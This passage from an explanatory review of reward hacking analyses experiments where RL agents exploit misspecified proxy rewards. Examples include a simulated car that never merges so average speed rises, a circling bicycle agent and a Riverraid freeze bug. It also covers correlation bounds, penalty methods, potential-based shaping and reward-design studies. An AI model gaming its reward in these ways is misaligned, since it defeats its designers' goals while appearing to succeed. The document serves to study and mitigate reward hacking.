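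Closer proxies also tended to peak later, with a correlation of −0.34 between the angle and the amount of pressure at the peak. In these problems, better alignment therefore partly postponed hacking, but it also partly prevented it. Drop height, which compares the peak with the policy at full pressure, was smaller on average for closer proxies. More training could not have closed this gap, because at full pressure the agent already had the best policy for its proxy.

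Agents that gave more weight to later rewards had slightly larger falls. The fitted fall rises from 0.003 at a discount factor of 0 to 0.010 at a discount factor of 1. The number of states made no detectable difference, so we cannot assume that a small problem is safe or that a large one is worse.

The sparsity result is harder to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about what the setting means. The main text defines it as the fraction of reward values set to zero, but the appendix gives its standard value in the follow-up as 1, which would erase every reward. If the setting instead meant the fraction of values kept, the correlation of −0.09 would mean that denser rewards led to smaller falls. The version Karwowski and colleagues published in 2024 has the same inconsistency.

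We can use the discount results to check the direction of the sparsity effect. At the standard discount factor of 0.9, the line fitted to those results gives an average fall of 0.0095. The sparsity line should give about the same average at the standard problems' sparsity. It gives 0.0094 at a setting of 0 and 0.0024 at a setting of 1, so the standard problems probably had no values erased, and sparser rewards probably led to slightly smaller falls.

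Even if that reading is right, the result is weak evidence about whether a designer should choose a sparse proxy. Karwowski and colleagues zeroed values in the true reward as well as in the proxy, whereas a designer can change only the proxy. They also mixed the two rewards after zeroing them. If they chose the zeros separately, erasing 90 percent of each reward would leave nonzero values in 10 percent of places in the true reward and about 19 percent in an evenly mixed proxy. In the main experiment, at least, most of the erased values were penalties, so a "sparser" reward mainly let the agent take more steps without a penalty. At the sparsest end of the scale, erasing 95 percent of the values in a problem with 20 states leaves only one.

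There is also a theoretical reason to expect density to matter little by itself when a computer solves the problem exactly. A designer can give every state s a score, Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to a new state s′. This addition can make a sparse reward dense, but as *STARC* explains, it never changes how the reward ranks policies. The angle to the true reward also stays the same. In both methods that Karwowski and colleagues used, the addition shifts the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so the agent would make the same choices as before at every level of pressure. A denser reward can lead to a larger fall in these problems only if it also changes which policies the reward favours. Shihab and colleagues report a significant effect of density, but in reinforcement-learning experiments, where density can also affect what the agent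 learns.

The significance tests in the follow-up also need care. Karwowski and colleagues report 1,000 problems for each property, but the p-values are so small that they imply nearly 10,000 data points. They probably counted the ten proxies for each problem as independent, although all ten share the same states, transitions and true reward. The reported p-value for sparsity is about 10⁻¹⁹, but with 1,000 independent observations the same correlation would give about 0.004, and the discount correlation would give about 0.02. The angle result would still be highly significant. The evidence that angle matters is therefore solid, but the evidence for the already tiny effects of sparsity and discounting is weaker than the reported p-values suggest.

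### What later work has added

Another commenter on the LessWrong summary objected that proxies usually fail because they generalise badly, not because they are approximate. If a proxy return were always within 0.1 of the true return, the best policy for the proxy could fall short of the best possible true return by at most 0.2. Serious failures happen when a proxy is accurate for ordinary behaviour and then stops being accurate at all. The commenter's example was a British scheme to reduce the number of snakes by paying for dead ones, which led people to farm snakes.

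One of the paper's authors agreed that the angle often fails to match how close two rewards seem. It gives equal weight to every action in every state, however rarely anyone would take it. Paying for dead snakes seems close to rewarding a reduction in snakes if we consider only people who hunt wild ones, but the angle also reflects what happens when people farm them. The angle can cover such cases, but the random proxies in the experiment hardly resemble them. Each was a mixture with the same share of the true reward everywhere and the error spread over all the states. Designers' mistakes are more likely to cluster in situations they never considered, so neither the 19.3 percent nor the small average falls should carry over to real proxies.

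Laidlaw and colleagues measure the correlation between the proxy and the true reward only over a base policy's usual behaviour. They propose a penalty that keeps the agent close to that behaviour when the correlation is weak. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their framework with robust optimisation, which plans for the worst case. The size of the proxy's errors matters as well as their location. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result about the outcomes with the highest proxy scores. As extreme errors in the proxy become more common relative to extreme values of the true goal, the correlation between proxy and goal among these outcomes shrinks towards zero and then becomes negative, so further optimisation does harm. Karwowski and colleagues drew their rewards from limited ranges, which excluded such errors.

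The true return can fall much further than it did in the random problems. The cleaning robot ended with a true return of 1, still twice what it earned by tossing coins. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent does far worse than an untrained one. In its model, the reward depends only on the final outcome, and the great majority of possible outcomes are bad. An untrained humanoid robot would fall over and do no harm, while a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary reward could rearrange the world into almost anything. The paper proves that designing a proxy good enough to avoid this would take an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and gives valuable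 results, much as stopping at the turn does for the cleaning robot.

It is less clear how far the geometry applies to language models. Another LessWrong commenter doubted that training one resembles a climb through a shape made of occupancy measures. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, cite the geometric explanation but take a different approach, asking how much optimisation a learned proxy can support. The proxy in their model learns from M comparisons, each recording which of two responses is better. They measure optimisation pressure by K, the divergence between the trained policy's response probabilities and those of the policy it started from. The gain in true reward is then at most

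$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ here is the spread of true rewards across responses and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, extra pressure cannot raise this limit. The formula describes a levelling-off and does not predict how far the true reward might fall afterwards.

To test the predicted relationship, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true objective and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its judgements, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The relationship accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance. It implies that the amount of useful optimisation grows slowly as proxies improve. If pM rises from a thousand to a million, the useful value of K goes from about 7.6 to 14.5, and the largest possible gain in true reward grows by only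 38 percent.

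## Proxies that correlate with the goal until they are optimised

A designer's proxy, unlike the random proxies in the exactly solved problems, might leave out one cost or reward something that usually, but not always, goes with the goal. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic test of such proxies with reinforcement learning agents. They built nine proxies by hand, and for five of them the true reward fell as the agents became more capable.

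### Nine hand-built proxies

Pan and colleagues used four simulated tasks. In one, the agent controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. In another, it tightens or relaxes social distancing rules during a COVID-19 epidemic. The other two tasks are giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

The proxies contain three kinds of error. A proxy with the wrong weights includes everything the designer cares about but gives some of it too little importance. A proxy with the wrong concept replaces or omits part of the goal, for example by rewarding speed when the goal is a short journey. A proxy with the wrong scope covers only part of the environment, such as the traffic near one junction.

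| Task | Error in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | Weights | No | No |
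| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Surviving without shooting in place of points | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for three of the four proxies with the wrong concept and for one of the four with the wrong weights. Pan and colleagues chose the nine proxies, so these fractions don't measure how often designers' proxies fail in general.

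For each proxy, Pan and colleagues trained agents with neural networks of different sizes. Depending on the task, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward and less true reward. For four proxies, the agent switched to a different strategy at a certain network size, and the proxy reward suddenly jumped while the true reward dropped. The researchers call this a phase transition.

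The clearest case involves cars joining a highway from an on-ramp. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy rewards the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. In an invented example, 20 highway cars travel at 20 metres per second when one car merges at the same speed, and at 25 when it stays stopped on the ramp. Stopping the car raises the average speed of all 21 cars from 20 to about 23.8 metres per second, even though its passengers never arrive.

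The epidemic agent with a larger network imposed restrictions earlier. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, and its proxy rewarded both. However, it imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection, which the true reward penalised as politically damaging.

In Riverraid, a proxy based on the wrong concept did not cause this harm. The proxy rewarded the agent for surviving longer and shooting less, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which earned a high proxy reward. Comparing the two rewards during normal play would not have revealed this bug.

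Pan and colleagues varied other sources of capability besides network size, including the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The table lists no fall for that proxy, apparently because its entries track changes in network size. Whether a proxy counts as hacked can therefore depend on which kind of optimisation pressure an experimenter increases, which complicates comparisons between rewards that agents learn from at different speeds.

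Sudden shifts also make hacking hard to predict from smaller agents. Pan and colleagues tried to detect it by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 percent, and every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one of the five test sets.

### Correlation and the choice of base policy

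Pan and colleagues tested whether the five proxies failed because they had little to do with the goal. They measured the correlation between proxy and true reward at two checkpoints, an early one from the first 1 percent of training and a trained one with the highest proxy reward. They ran each checkpoint for 30 rollouts, or complete runs of the task.

In the cases examined, agents did not hack proxies that correlated very strongly with the true reward. The true reward fell furthest when agents optimised the one negatively correlated proxy, average speed in the merging task. Agents also hacked some proxies with a clear positive correlation. The correlation was usually lower at the trained checkpoint than at the early one, though still high.

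Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking covers such cases because it requires the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward only under a base policy. A policy optimised for the proxy counts as hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes a reward that is simply the opposite of the goal, since nobody would call the resulting failure an exploit. They call a proxy hackable if an optimal policy for it earns less true reward than the base policy.

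Both the threshold and the correlation depend on the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same merging task, proxy (average speed) and true objective (commute time), and found a clear positive correlation. Their base policy imitated a standard model of human driving, whereas Pan and colleagues sampled agents that were learning to maximise speed. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the exploit was almost absent from Laidlaw and colleagues' data. The results may also differ partly because Laidlaw and colleagues compared rewards at individual moments, while Pan and colleagues compared them over whole rollouts.

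### How much true reward a correlation guarantees

If we know the correlation and how far the trained agent has moved from the base policy, we can calculate the largest possible loss of true reward. We first put both rewards on the same scale by subtracting the base policy's average and dividing by the standard deviation:

$$Z = \frac{R-m}{\sigma}, \qquad \tilde{Z} = \frac{\tilde{R}-\tilde{m}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

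Over the base policy's visits, both standardised rewards have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of r. We can then split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an error, E:

$$\tilde{Z} = rZ + E$$

Under the base policy, E averages 0 and has a variance of 1 − r². Now let g be the average of Z over the trained agent's visits, which is its true gain over the base policy in standard deviations. Let g̃ be its proxy gain and e its average error. Averaging both sides of the equation gives g̃ = rg + e, so

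$$g = \frac{\tilde{g} - e}{r}$$

The true gain is lowest when the agent collects as much error as possible. Since the error averages 0 under the base policy, the agent can collect it only by changing which states and actions it visits. Let b be the share of the base policy's visits that go to a given state and action, and q the trained agent's share, with later visits again counting for less. The chi-squared divergence measures the total change:

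$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{(q-b)^2}{b}$$

A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, limits e to at most the standard deviation of the error multiplied by the square root of this divergence. Substituting that limit gives the bound that Laidlaw and colleagues prove:

$$g \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde{g} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose an agent has a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 2. An agent has this divergence if, for example, it spends all its time on things the base policy does a third of the time, in the same proportions as the base policy. With a correlation of 0.8, the square-root term is about 0.85, so the true gain is at least (1 − 0.85) / 0.8, or about 0.19. With a correlation of 0.5, the term is about 1.22, and the agent could lose up to about 0.45 in true reward.

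*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* gives a sharper bound:

$$g \ge r\tilde{g} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde{g}^2}$$

This bound is tighter because part of the change in the agent's visits must produce the proxy gain, so less of the change can add error. The table compares the bounds for the same agent.

| Correlation, r | Lowest true gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Lowest true gain, sharper bound |
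|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.16 | −0.65 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Both bounds reach zero at the same correlation, about 0.71 in this example. The sharper bound therefore gives a better estimate of how much the agent could lose, but it does not make any additional agents safe. In general, either bound guarantees a gain only if

$$r^2 > 1 - \frac{\tilde{g}^2}{\chi^2}$$

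This is another form of the condition from the cleaning robot's turn, because it requires two angles to add up to less than 90 degrees.

The required correlation rises quickly when an agent does things that the base policy rarely does. An agent that spends all its time on what the base policy does 1 percent of the time has a divergence of 99. With a correlation of 0.8, it would need a proxy gain of about 6 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. If the base policy never does what the agent does, as when a car learns to wait on the ramp forever, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing at any correlation below 1.

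A designer also has to estimate the correlation, which requires knowing the true reward for at least a sample of behaviour. *Robust Optimization* suggests a standard confidence interval for the estimate. If we treat 30 rollouts as independent and measure a correlation of 0.8, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.90. The agent in the example would be safe if the true correlation were 0.90, but not if it were 0.62.

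The bounds are worst-case, so an agent without a guarantee may still do well. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there is a problem where some policy improves both the proxy and true rewards but their bound never guarantees an improvement. For any such correlation, there is also a problem where maximising the bound leads to the best policy for the true reward. We therefore cannot tell from the correlation alone which kind of problem we have.

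### Training with a penalty for unusual behaviour

The bound is a reason to reward an agent for its proxy score minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this method on traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks based on those of Pan and colleagues, and on two others. In the first of the two, a robot waters tomatoes in a grid, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. In the second, a language model learns from a small reward model, and a larger reward model supplies the true reward.

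The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, where higher is better. The penalty column shows the best result among the penalties tried.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
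| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

All five proxies correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy, and training on any of them without a penalty led to hacking. This five-out-of-five rate does not show how often such proxies lead to hacking in general, because Laidlaw and colleagues picked tasks already known for reward hacking and tuned the training settings to ensure it occurred.

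In the insulin and epidemic tasks, training produced policies clearly better than the base policy only when the penalty was based on the states and actions that the agent reaches. The usual penalty in language-model training instead compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action. By that measure, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost identical to the base policy, yet over thousands of steps it can push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on the states reached detects this change in glucose.

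The traffic results also show that hacking frequency can change greatly while the correlation stays the same. The proxy, the true reward and the base policy were the same throughout. At one penalty strength, all five agents did far worse than the base policy. At twice that strength, the median agent did well, but the spread was so large that one or two of the five must have hacked. At four times the original strength, all five did better than the base policy.

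Choosing the strength is difficult in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best results by looking at the true reward, which a designer usually cannot do.

### What later experiments found

*Robust Optimization* trains an agent to do as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation between the proxy and the true reward. If the designer assumes a low correlation, the method puts more weight on staying close to the reference policy, which plays the same role as the base policy. On each of four tasks, the researchers repeated the training with assumed correlations from 0.1 to 0.9, without changing the proxy or the true reward.

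The agents beat the reference policy only when the researchers assumed a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 in the traffic task, between 0.2 and 0.6 in the tomato task, and at least 0.7 in the epidemic and insulin tasks. The average true reward was below the reference policy's in 23 of the 36 combinations of task and assumed correlation.

Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, those 23 results would count as hacking, but many probably involved no exploit. An agent trained under a low assumed correlation should stay close to the reference policy, so if it scores far below that policy, training may simply have gone badly. The method also uses another neural network to estimate how far the agent has moved from that policy, and the estimate can be wrong.

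The researchers then evaluated the same trained agents at different correlations. For the traffic agent with the best worst-case return, the worst possible true reward was about 2,795 standard deviations below the reference policy at a correlation of 0.1, and 22 below at 0.9. The agent's actual true reward was better than the reference policy's, so the worst case was a poor prediction of how it performed.

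In the traffic and epidemic environments, the researchers also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each correlation and calculated each agent's average result. Results varied more across true rewards at lower correlations. This wider spread could put more results below the reference policy's, but the paper reports averages and spreads, not the share of cases that count as hacking.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* changes the proxy instead of restraining the agent. The method trains an agent on the proxy and collects judgements on whether the agent's behaviour or a reference policy's is better. It uses these judgements to learn a correction to the proxy, which mainly lowers the reward for steps that the proxy overvalued. It then trains a new agent and repeats the process.

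In simulations of the traffic, epidemic, insulin and tomato tasks, this method matched or beat every alternative the researchers tried, and its agents outperformed the reference policy in all four. The judgements came from a program that used the true reward, and people might give less consistent ones. In the insulin task, agents trained for much longer on the repaired reward eventually got worse again.

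The researchers did not report how the repairs changed the correlation, but the change could be small. A repair that lowers the reward for stopping on the ramp could remove the exploit, but it would hardly affect a correlation measured on ordinary drivers, who rarely stop there. Two proxies with nearly the same correlation under a base policy may therefore lead to very different amounts of hacking.

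### Correlation and hacking frequency

A high correlation between the proxy and the goal is reassuring if the agent's behaviour stays close to what the designer measured. The correlation needed depends on the proxy's largest errors. If extreme errors are common, the correlation can become negative among the options with the highest proxy scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors are normally distributed, the correlation falls only slowly as selection becomes stricter. It also shows that safely selecting the top 1 percent can require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are independent of the goal, a correlation that high means their standard deviation is only about 1 percent of the goal's.

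The frequency of extreme errors alone does not predict the harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which large errors tend to occur where the goal's value is low. There, making extreme errors less common makes the goal's value fall faster as selection becomes stricter. Both papers model selection from a fixed set of options, so neither describes how an agent discovers an exploit during training.

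*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a common family of training algorithms and shows that errors in the proxy reward have a negligible effect if they concern outputs with a low proxy reward, or outputs that the agent was very unlikely to produce at the start. Some errors even help, because training can get stuck for a long time on mediocre outputs, and a proxy that scores them too low can speed up progress toward good ones. Such errors can lower the proxy's correlation with the true reward without causing hacking.

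Correlation is also symmetric, so swapping the proxy and the true reward leaves it unchanged under a given base policy, but the swap can change what happens when an agent optimises the proxy. Pan and colleagues trained an insulin agent to reduce health risk and used treatment cost as the true objective. Larger networks gave more insulin, and treatment became more expensive with no sudden shift. Laidlaw and colleagues did roughly the reverse. Their agent saved money but worsened the patient's health, and its true reward was about eight times as far below zero as the base policy's. The two experiments used different base policies and training methods, so the swap may not explain the whole difference in outcomes.

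The severity of reward hacking is a poor guide to its frequency. To test their detectors, Pan and colleagues labelled agents as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. They labelled 7 of the 23 agents trained on average speed in the merging task as problematic. This was the lowest share in any of the five test sets, even though true reward fell further with this proxy than with any other negatively correlated proxy. The share depends on which network sizes they tested and leaves out agents they found ambiguous. The same proxy would probably have had a higher hacking rate if they had included more large networks.

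None of these experiments held the task, agent and training fixed, varied the actual correlation, and counted how many agents hacked. The evidence supports treating a negative correlation as a warning and a very high one as some reassurance, but it isn't enough to predict a hacking rate from a value such as 0.8.

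## How dense rewards create and remove exploits

An agent may hack a reward because the exploit earns more reward than the intended behaviour, or because it finds the exploit first and never tries much else. Intermediate rewards can make an exploit earn more reward than completing the task, as in the boat race, but they can also lead the agent to the intended behaviour before it settles on an exploit.

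### A loop that pays more than the goal

Suppose the designer of the six-cell corridor gives the agent 10 points for reaching cell 5. To speed up learning, the designer also gives 1 point for every step toward the goal and nothing for a step back. This raises the reward density from 0.1 to 0.5.

An agent that walks straight to the goal earns 1 point on each of its five steps and another 10 on the last. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, its return is

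$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 + (10 \times 0.66) = 10.66$$

An agent that steps back and forth between cells 0 and 1 earns a point on every other step forever. Its return is 1/(1 − γ²), or 5.26, which is less than the return from walking to the goal.

With γ at 0.99, walking to the goal is worth 14.51 and stepping back and forth is worth 50.25. The best policy is to walk to cell 4, one step short of the goal, and go back and forth between cells 4 and 3, which is worth 51.73. Looping becomes the best policy once γ passes about 0.956. A designer who tested this reward with γ at 0.9 would see no exploit, and someone who later raised γ to give future rewards more weight would create one without changing the reward. At 0.99, the reward for arrival would have to be about 49 points to make finishing the best policy.

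In an early real case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected the reward for about half of each lap, while it was heading toward the goal, and received no penalty for the other half.

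*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, describes the bicycle as circling the goal, which doesn't match the original account. The list also includes a soccer robot whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball. It learned to vibrate against the ball to touch it as often as possible.

### Removing the loop and keeping the density

Charging the corridor agent a point for every step back would end the loop. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of this repair, which is called potential-based shaping. The designer adds the same term that left the ranking of policies unchanged in the exactly solved problems, based on a score Φ for each state, called its potential:

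$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the corridor, the potential can be the negative of the number of steps left to the goal, which makes it −5 in cell 0 and 0 in cell 5. With γ = 0.99, stepping from cell 0 to cell 1 gives a reward of (0.99 × −4) + 5 = 1.04, and stepping back gives (0.99 × −5) + 4 = −0.95.

To see why no policy gains an advantage, add up the shaping rewards over an episode of T steps. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The next contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and its second term cancels the first term of the step before. Every potential between the start and the end cancels in this way, which leaves

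$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the agent reaches the goal, Φ(s_T) is 0. If it never does, γ^T shrinks to zero as the episode goes on. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is 5 in the corridor. Every policy therefore gains exactly 5 points, and the differences between policies do not change. The table shows the returns with γ at 0.99.

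| Policy | Arrival reward only | With 1 point per step forward | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 9.61 | 14.51 | 14.61 |
| Go back and forth between cells 0 and 1 | 0 | 50.25 | 5.00 |
| Walk to cell 4, then go back and forth | 0 | 51.73 | 5.00 |
| Push against the wall in cell 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

Even the agent at the wall gets its 5 points, at 0.05 per step. With zero as the baseline, the shaped reward is positive on six of the ten transitions, so its density is 0.6. The safe reward is therefore slightly denser than the one with the exploit. Whether a reward can be exploited depends on whether the agent can return to the same state with a net gain. It can when a step forward is rewarded and a step back isn't penalized, or when a boat's targets reappear. A potential doesn't allow this, because it returns to its old value when the agent returns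 to the state.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added reward without this form makes a worse policy look best in at least one environment. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to know something about that environment to be sure.

The proof requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode can end, and designers can easily break this condition. If one ending has a higher potential than another, the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) can reward the agent for stopping there. Giving every ending the same potential is not enough when γ is below 1, because a positive potential then rewards the agent for ending sooner and a negative one for ending later. A time limit that cuts an episode short can cause similar problems.

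Potential-based shaping also speeds up learning, which is why designers use it. Ng and colleagues tested it in grid worlds where an agent had to reach the opposite corner, in one case after collecting numbered flags in order. With potentials based on the distance to the goal or the number of flags collected, the agents needed much less training. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why. Many algorithms keep a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. Wiewiora proved that adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as starting those estimates at the potentials and training on the original reward. The potentials therefore act as a first guess about which states are good, and experience gradually corrects it. A bad guess slows learning but does not change which behaviour the reward favours.

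### What experts do when they write dense rewards

Most designers don't restrict themselves to potentials. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners and found that 92 percent had used trial and error to write their most recent reward. To test how well trial and error works, the researchers gave 30 people with training or research experience in the field, most of them PhD students, an hour to train an agent on a small task.

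In the task, food sits in one corner of a grid and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, and its goal is to be hungry on as few of them as possible. It is hungry on any step unless it ate on the step before. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty on each step. A natural sparse reward gives 1 point for each step without hunger. Participants could choose their own reward by setting four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings. They earned a bonus if their agent was among the ten best at avoiding hunger.

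Twenty-nine of the 30 participants changed the sparse reward into a shaped one, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse version. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the real task as the best policy for the sparse reward.

| Outcome | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Reward worked when food and water were in adjacent corners | 25 of 30 (83%) |
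| Reward worked for every placement of food and water | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Reward failed for at least one placement | 16 of 30 (53%) |

One participant's reward function gave the agent −1 when it was hungry and thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. The best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. In the smaller of the two grids, the food can be nine steps from the water. An agent walking to the food becomes thirsty on the way about 61 percent of the time, and then receives −1 on each step back to the water. By a rough calculation, regular trips to the food average about zero reward per step, while staying at the water averages close to 0.3.

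The participant ranked the four situations sensibly but mistakenly gave a positive reward for an intermediate one that the agent could stay in. Rewarding steps forward in the corridor is the same mistake. Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of participants set rewards by asking how good each situation was, and only 30 percent mentioned how the rewards would add up over time.

These failures come from exact calculation, so they show how often the reward itself favoured the wrong behaviour, which may differ from how often agents trained on it would have hacked. The task was also unusual because it allowed only four numbers and gave participants an hour. Participants might have designed better rewards with more time, though there would be many more ways to get a reward wrong for a real robot.

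Many rewards also suited only the algorithm the participant was using. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They called a participant's final reward overfitted if an earlier attempt beat it by at least 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, an average of four steps per episode, with any of the three algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy placements, 15 (68 percent) had overfitted. In the most striking example, one algorithm averaged about 28 steps without hunger per episode on a reward the participant had abandoned, and 0.2 on the one they submitted.

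Computer experiments on the same task gave similar results. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When they changed the algorithm, using 107 rewards, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.25.

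The best reward was often the sparse reward or a rescaled version of it. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the sparse one. With γ at 0.99, the best of the 5,196 gave 0.5 for any step without hunger and −0.05 for any other step. It ignores thirst, so it is the sparse reward on a different scale. These results do not settle whether sparse or dense rewards are better, because an earlier search on a version of the task without a time limit favoured a reward that included drinking as a subgoal. But they do mean that the participants gave up an accurate reward for an unreliable gain in learning speed.

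### When sparse rewards beat shaped ones

Dense rewards also did worse in a well-known robotics comparison. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push a box across a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a distant target, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. The sparse reward was −1 on every step until the object was close enough to its target, and 0 once it was.

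An ordinary learning algorithm solved none of the three tasks with this reward, because its attempts almost never succeeded. With hindsight replay added, the arm learned all three almost perfectly. Hindsight replay stores each attempt twice, once with the intended target and once with the place where the object ended up as the target, so a miss also provides a successful example of hitting a different spot.

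Next, the researchers replaced the sparse reward with several shaped ones. Some depended on the object's distance from the target after each step, and others on how much the distance had shrunk. Neither algorithm solved any task with any of these rewards. Rescaling the distances didn't help, and neither did a bonus for moving the gripper toward the object.

Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two explanations. The shaped rewards measured something quite different from success, which depended only on whether the object was close enough to the goal at the end of the episode. The shaped rewards also penalized clumsy attempts, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

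Suppose the box is 20 centimetres from the target and the reward on each step is minus the squared distance. If the arm can't aim yet and knocks the box 5 centimetres in a random direction, the average squared distance rises from 400 to 400 + 25 = 425. So until the arm can aim, it gets more reward on average by leaving the box alone. The sparse reward stays at −1 after a bad push, so practising doesn't lower it.

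An arm that avoids touching the box has failed to learn the task, but it has not hacked the reward, because it would score higher by completing the task. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often hacking occurs. It shows that a denser reward can make the intended behaviour harder to find, even when the reward increases steadily as the object nears the target.

The finding has held up only in part. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* (2018), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compared sparse and dense rewards on new tasks with a robot arm and a robot hand. This time hindsight replay did learn from dense rewards, though on most tasks it did worse than with sparse ones. Without hindsight replay, the algorithm mostly failed with both. A NeurIPS reviewer of the original paper had also pointed out that the evidence lacked a test of hindsight replay combined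 with shaping on a task where shaping was already known to work by itself.

Hindsight replay makes feedback more frequent, so the result is not evidence that rare feedback works better. In a simpler puzzle from the same paper, the agent has to turn one string of zeros and ones into another by flipping one digit at a time. An ordinary algorithm with a sparse reward solved the puzzle for strings of up to 13 digits, and with hindsight replay it solved strings of up to 50. It improved because at least half of the attempts replayed during training then contained a success. Hindsight replay does not change the definition of success, so it has the main benefit of a dense reward without adding intermediate rewards that the agent could exploit. It works only for tasks in which the designer can relabel a failure as a success at something else.

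### Exploits that are easier to find than the task

A sparse reward that ignores partial progress does not guide an agent towards the task. The algorithm reinforces whatever behaviour first earns a reward, which may be an exploit.

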